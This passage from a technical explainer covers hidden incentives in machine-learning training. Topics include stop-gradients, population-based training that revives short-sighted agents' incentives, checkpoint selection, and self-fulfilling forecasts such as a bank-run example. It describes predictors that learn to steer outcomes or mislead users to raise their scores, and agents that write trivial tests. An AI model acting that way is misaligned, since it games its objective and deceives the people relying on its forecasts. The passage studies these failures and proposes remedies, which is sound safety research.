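In these terms, a stop-gradient hides an incentive without removing it, because the loss still depends on the earlier weights. A different training procedure could reveal the incentive even with the same loss.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a learner should act on any incentive that training reveals.

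In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error summed over both. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is 0. If the learner's second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zeros then has an average loss of 2 per step. One that always predicts 0 for the first number and slightly more than 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to its loss on the second but removes the loss of 1 on the first, so its average loss is about 1.25.

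Gradient descent doesn't find this trick. The gradient on the second prediction depends only on the error in that prediction, which pulls it towards zero. The gradient doesn't include the reduction in loss at the next step, because the program never differentiates through the rule that sets the variance. No stop-gradient is needed, since the environment is already outside the gradient calculation.

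In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Training gives no weight to future reward, so an agent that learns only from the current reward should defect, and cooperation is the sign that the hidden incentive is affecting the agent's behavior.

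Plain gradient descent on the first test and a simple policy-gradient method on the second almost never revealed the incentives.

### Copying the best of several learners

Krueger and colleagues next added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained by the same short-sighted method, but with large populations and short intervals, many now predicted more than 0.5 in the first test or cooperated in the second.

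One reason is that selection can account for effects over more steps than the gradient does. A prediction that raises a learner's loss at one step may lead to a lower loss two steps later, when the program compares the population. The program then copies the weights that produced both the increase and the later reduction.

But incentives also came out when the program selected after every step, using only that step's reward. This can happen because an agent's present behaviour is a clue to its past behaviour. If an agent cooperates with probability c at every step, its average reward is

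c − 0.5c − 0.5 = (c − 1)/2

The c comes from cooperating last time, and the −0.5c is the penalty for cooperating now. An agent with c = 0.9 gets an average reward of −0.05 and one with c = 0.1 gets −0.45, so choosing the agent with the higher reward tends to choose the more cooperative one. The gradient doesn't reflect this difference, because it is computed with the previous action held fixed.

Defectors can still spread briefly. In a population that always cooperates, an agent that switches to defection earns 0.5 at first, and the program copies it. From the next step on, it plays against its own defection and earns −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0, so selection can remove it.

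To separate the two mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a policy-gradient method that adjusted each learner's weights to raise its total reward over an interval. This revealed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if optimizing over multiple steps was responsible.

They found the second mechanism on its own in Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, although it ignored future reward and nobody selected among the runs. Q-learning tends to repeat its last action, so most defections follow a defection and earn −0.5, while most acts of cooperation follow cooperation and earn 0. The estimates then credit cooperation with reward that came from the previous action. This failure occurred only with an unusual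 start, in which the agent had an artificial memory of an unrewarding defection and the first step treated it as having just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the next learner in that copy gets the benefit of its action. A learner that cooperates then lowers its own reward and raises a competitor's, so selection no longer favors cooperators.

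In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when a population of ten faced selection after every step. With Q-learning, there was no run in which agents cooperated most of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type of article, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders and copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, without changing any settings. Copying raised accuracy faster, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. Recommenders trained with copying had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was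 below 60%.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no copying. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this simulation because the copies of the environment drift apart. A recommender that has adapted to one group of readers may be a poor fit for the next group. The simulation changes its readers by design, so it shows that selection can increase such changes but not how large they would be on a real news site.

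### Choosing a checkpoint by a detached metric

Any decision about which weights or settings to keep can create the same kind of pressure as population-based training if it depends on a detached loss. Treutlein and Hudson, who study AI systems built only to make predictions, point out that a search over learning algorithms could get around a stop-gradient if it scored each algorithm by its total loss over an episode, because it would favor algorithms that improve their own future data.

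Choosing among trained networks once has a limited effect. Suppose a designer trains 20 networks that differ only in their random seeds and keeps the one with the best detached score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If a property of the early layers has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, it will average 0.93 standard deviations higher in the chosen network than in a typical one.

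Choosing one of 20 networks by score passes at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits of information from the score to the weights, whereas a gradient provides a number for every weight at every step. A single choice can therefore favour a trait that already varies between the networks, but it can't build a complicated mechanism that none of them contains. Repeated selection has a stronger effect if training continues from the winners, because small differences can then add up.

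The final loss can also influence the early blocks less directly, through the choice of settings. If a designer compares several local losses and adopts the one that gives the lowest final loss, the final loss has helped decide what the early blocks learn. Some of the remedies described earlier, such as predicting the token after next only at the first block, came from such comparisons. This influence matters if the aim is to keep the final loss from shaping the early blocks, but not if the aim is to save memory.

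The same applies to agents trained with MONA, which gives actions no credit for later rewards. In the earlier programming example, a designer who trains many such agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward will choose one that writes trivial tests, if any of them happens to do so.

To avoid selecting a network by the detached metric, a designer can fix the settings and stopping point in advance, or choose them using a loss that is allowed to train the early layers. The designer can then use the detached metric to report how well the chosen network works. If the designer discards the network because of a bad result and trains another, the metric becomes a selection criterion again.

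### Predictions that change the outcome

Data provide a route for influence when people act on a network's predictions. Suppose that after a forecast of p, an event happens with probability

q = 0.3 + 0.25p

For example, a forecast that a product will sell out may persuade more people to buy it. With squared error, the expected loss is

L = q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p²

If training treats the outcome as fixed, the gradient is 2(p − q). It is zero only at p = q, which gives p = 0.40. The event then happens 40% of the time, so the forecast is accurate.

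The full gradient also counts the forecast's effect on the event:

2(p − q) + 0.25·(1 − 2p)

At p = 0.40, the second term is 0.05, so gradient descent lowers the forecast further. It settles at p = 0.35, where the true probability is 0.3875:

| | Forecast | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome detached | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Full gradient | 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.23875 |

The second forecast is less accurate but has a slightly lower loss. Lowering the forecast makes the event less likely and so easier to predict, which reduces the loss by 0.0027, while the inaccuracy adds only 0.0014. Detaching the outcome removes this incentive to influence the event, but the accurate forecast still raises the event's probability from 0.30 to 0.40.

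Ordinary training on recorded outcomes already works like the detached version, because the program receives each outcome as a 0 or 1 and cannot differentiate through the people who produced it. Suppose a company starts with a forecast of 0, records what happens, trains a new model on the results, and repeats the process. The forecasts go from 0 to 0.30, then 0.375, then 0.394, and approach 0.40.

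In a deep network, this loop can reach layers that the forecast's loss does not train. Suppose a detached head predicts which articles readers will click, and a website uses its predictions to choose what to show. If the head favours sports, readers see and click more sports articles. When the website trains the whole network on the new click records with another loss, the early layers adapt to data that the head helped to produce. The table of losses and blocks from the first section can't show this effect. To measure it, the website could choose articles at random for a small group of readers and compare what the network learns from their data with what it learns from other readers' data.

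### When training brings back the incentive to steer

The protection depends on how the program computes the update. If the program treats the forecast as an action and its score as a reward, as policy-gradient methods do, training again optimises the full objective. Treutlein and Hudson add that the same happens if a network learns to estimate the score of every possible forecast and then outputs the one with the best estimate. In the example, both methods would tend towards 0.35.

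Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes even when no gradient passes through those outcomes. It might learn to search for forecasts with good expected scores, or it might learn from historical data, which it can't influence, and then behave differently once people act on its forecasts. Economic competition could also favour predictors whose forecasts make events easier to predict. These are possibilities rather than findings from trained systems.

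Changing how a predictor is scored only partly protects against steering. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied scoring rules that give honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. They found that when a forecast does influence the outcome, the one with the best expected score is almost never accurate, under fairly mild assumptions. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10 on average.

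For events with only two outcomes, a special score can make this error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the score must then make accuracy exponentially more important for some probabilities than for others, which would be impractical in training. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no such score exists for events with three or more outcomes.

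### Several forecasts that confirm themselves

Detaching the outcome works with any of these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues show in an appendix that the detached gradient is zero exactly where f(p), the true probability after a forecast of p, equals p, as long as the score always penalises small errors. Training can then settle only on a self-confirming forecast, one that is accurate once people have reacted to it. With small enough steps, training converges to such a forecast p from any nearby start if the slope of f at p is below 1.

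Some events have more than one self-confirming forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. A worrying forecast makes readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely:

f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)·(p − 0.6)·(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% all confirm themselves, but they behave differently in detached training:

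| Forecast | Slope of f | Detached training | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | Settles here | 0.09 |
| 60% | 1.225 | Moves away | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.64 | Settles here | 0.09 |

If the model initially forecasts a 50% chance that the bank will fail, the true probability becomes 47.6%, so training lowers the forecast, eventually to 10%. If it initially forecasts 70%, the true probability becomes 71.8%, so training raises the forecast, eventually to 90%. Whether the bank probably survives or probably fails therefore depends on the starting weights. Both final forecasts are accurate and have the same loss, so nothing in the procedure favors the harmless one.

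The full gradient would not help here. Across all possible forecasts, expected squared error is lowest when the predictor forecasts a run with certainty. The true probability of a run is then 94.6% and the loss is 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best reassuring forecast. Detaching the outcome removes this incentive towards the harmful result but doesn't create one towards the harmless result.

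Selecting models by their loss can bring back a harmful preference. Suppose the highest self-confirming forecast were 95% instead of 90%. Its expected loss would be 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for the forecast of 10%. If a newspaper trained several detached predictors from different starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, it would keep one that predicts a run.

Treutlein and Hudson still prefer detached training for predictors that can influence events. Such predictors output their actual estimates, which gives people better information, and they do not optimise the choice among self-confirming forecasts. This argument is good if all or most of the self-confirming forecasts are harmless. It is weak in the bank example, where the outcome depends on the starting weights.

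*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that if people refuse to act on forecasts that lead to bad outcomes, this only rules out forecasts that look bad. It adds that people may bring about even an obviously bad outcome if each of them has a reason to. In a bank run, for example, each customer is better off withdrawing early, although all of them would be better off if nobody did.

### Reporting a range, or making predictors compete

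One proposed way around the problem is to ask for an event's probability assuming nobody reads the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone will read it, so the answer applies to a situation that won't occur. In the first example, if the event has a probability of 0.30 without a forecast, the answer would be 0.30, but the true probability would be 0.375 once people had read it.

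Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events and tries to remove the predictor's choice among self-confirming answers. The predictor reports a set C of probabilities instead of a single number. The set has to satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

where f(C′) is the probability of the event if the predictor reports C′. If readers narrow the reported set down in any way and act on the narrower one, the true probability still lies in C, and every value in C comes from some such reading. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, so a fixed rule can require the predictor to report it. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains a single number.

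For a simple question, and under a mild assumption about how people react to ranges, the answer is an interval between the probability without a forecast and the self-confirming value reached by repeatedly asking for an updated forecast. If the chance of a bank run were 20% without a forecast, the updated forecasts would be 15.8%, 12.9% and so on towards 10%, giving an interval from 10% to 20%. This would leave out 90%, which is also self-confirming. A variant includes every self-confirming value, but for the bank its interval would cover at least 10% to 90%, which is of little use to a customer. The predictor also needs a good estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, which may be harder to get than the forecast itself.

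Hudson instead has the predictor forecast the outcome of each possible decision, and a user then chooses one. The forecast can influence the outcome only through that choice, but the predictor may score higher by misleading the user. Suppose option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports the true probabilities, the user chooses A, and its expected score is −0.69. If it reports a 20% chance of success for A and the true 25% for B, the user chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

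To remove this incentive, Hudson uses two or more predictors and subtracts the others' average score from each predictor's score. If steering the user towards an easier option raises all the scores equally, no predictor gains from it. Hudson proves that when the predictors all know the true probabilities and the user follows a suitable rule, the user chooses the best option. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee that result.

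Competition is closely related to detaching the user's choice. If D_a is the probability that the user chooses option a, and s_a is the predictor's expected score after that choice, the full gradient is

Σ_a D_a·∇s_a + Σ_a s_a·∇D_a

Detaching the choice removes the second sum, which rewards steering. Scoring the predictor relative to a detached copy of itself also removes this sum, because s_a in it becomes s_a − sg(s_a), which is always zero.

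Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. With the full gradient, the predictor became more accurate about the option the user chose but less accurate about the others, and the user's results stopped improving early. Hudson then tried to retrain a predictor that had already learned to steer. Detaching the choice worked about as well as making the predictor compete against an identical copy, as the formula suggests. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced steering faster and further, possibly because the user then tried a wider range of options during training. So even after a designer had cut the gradient that taught the predictor to steer, the remaining steering depended on the predictor's later training data.
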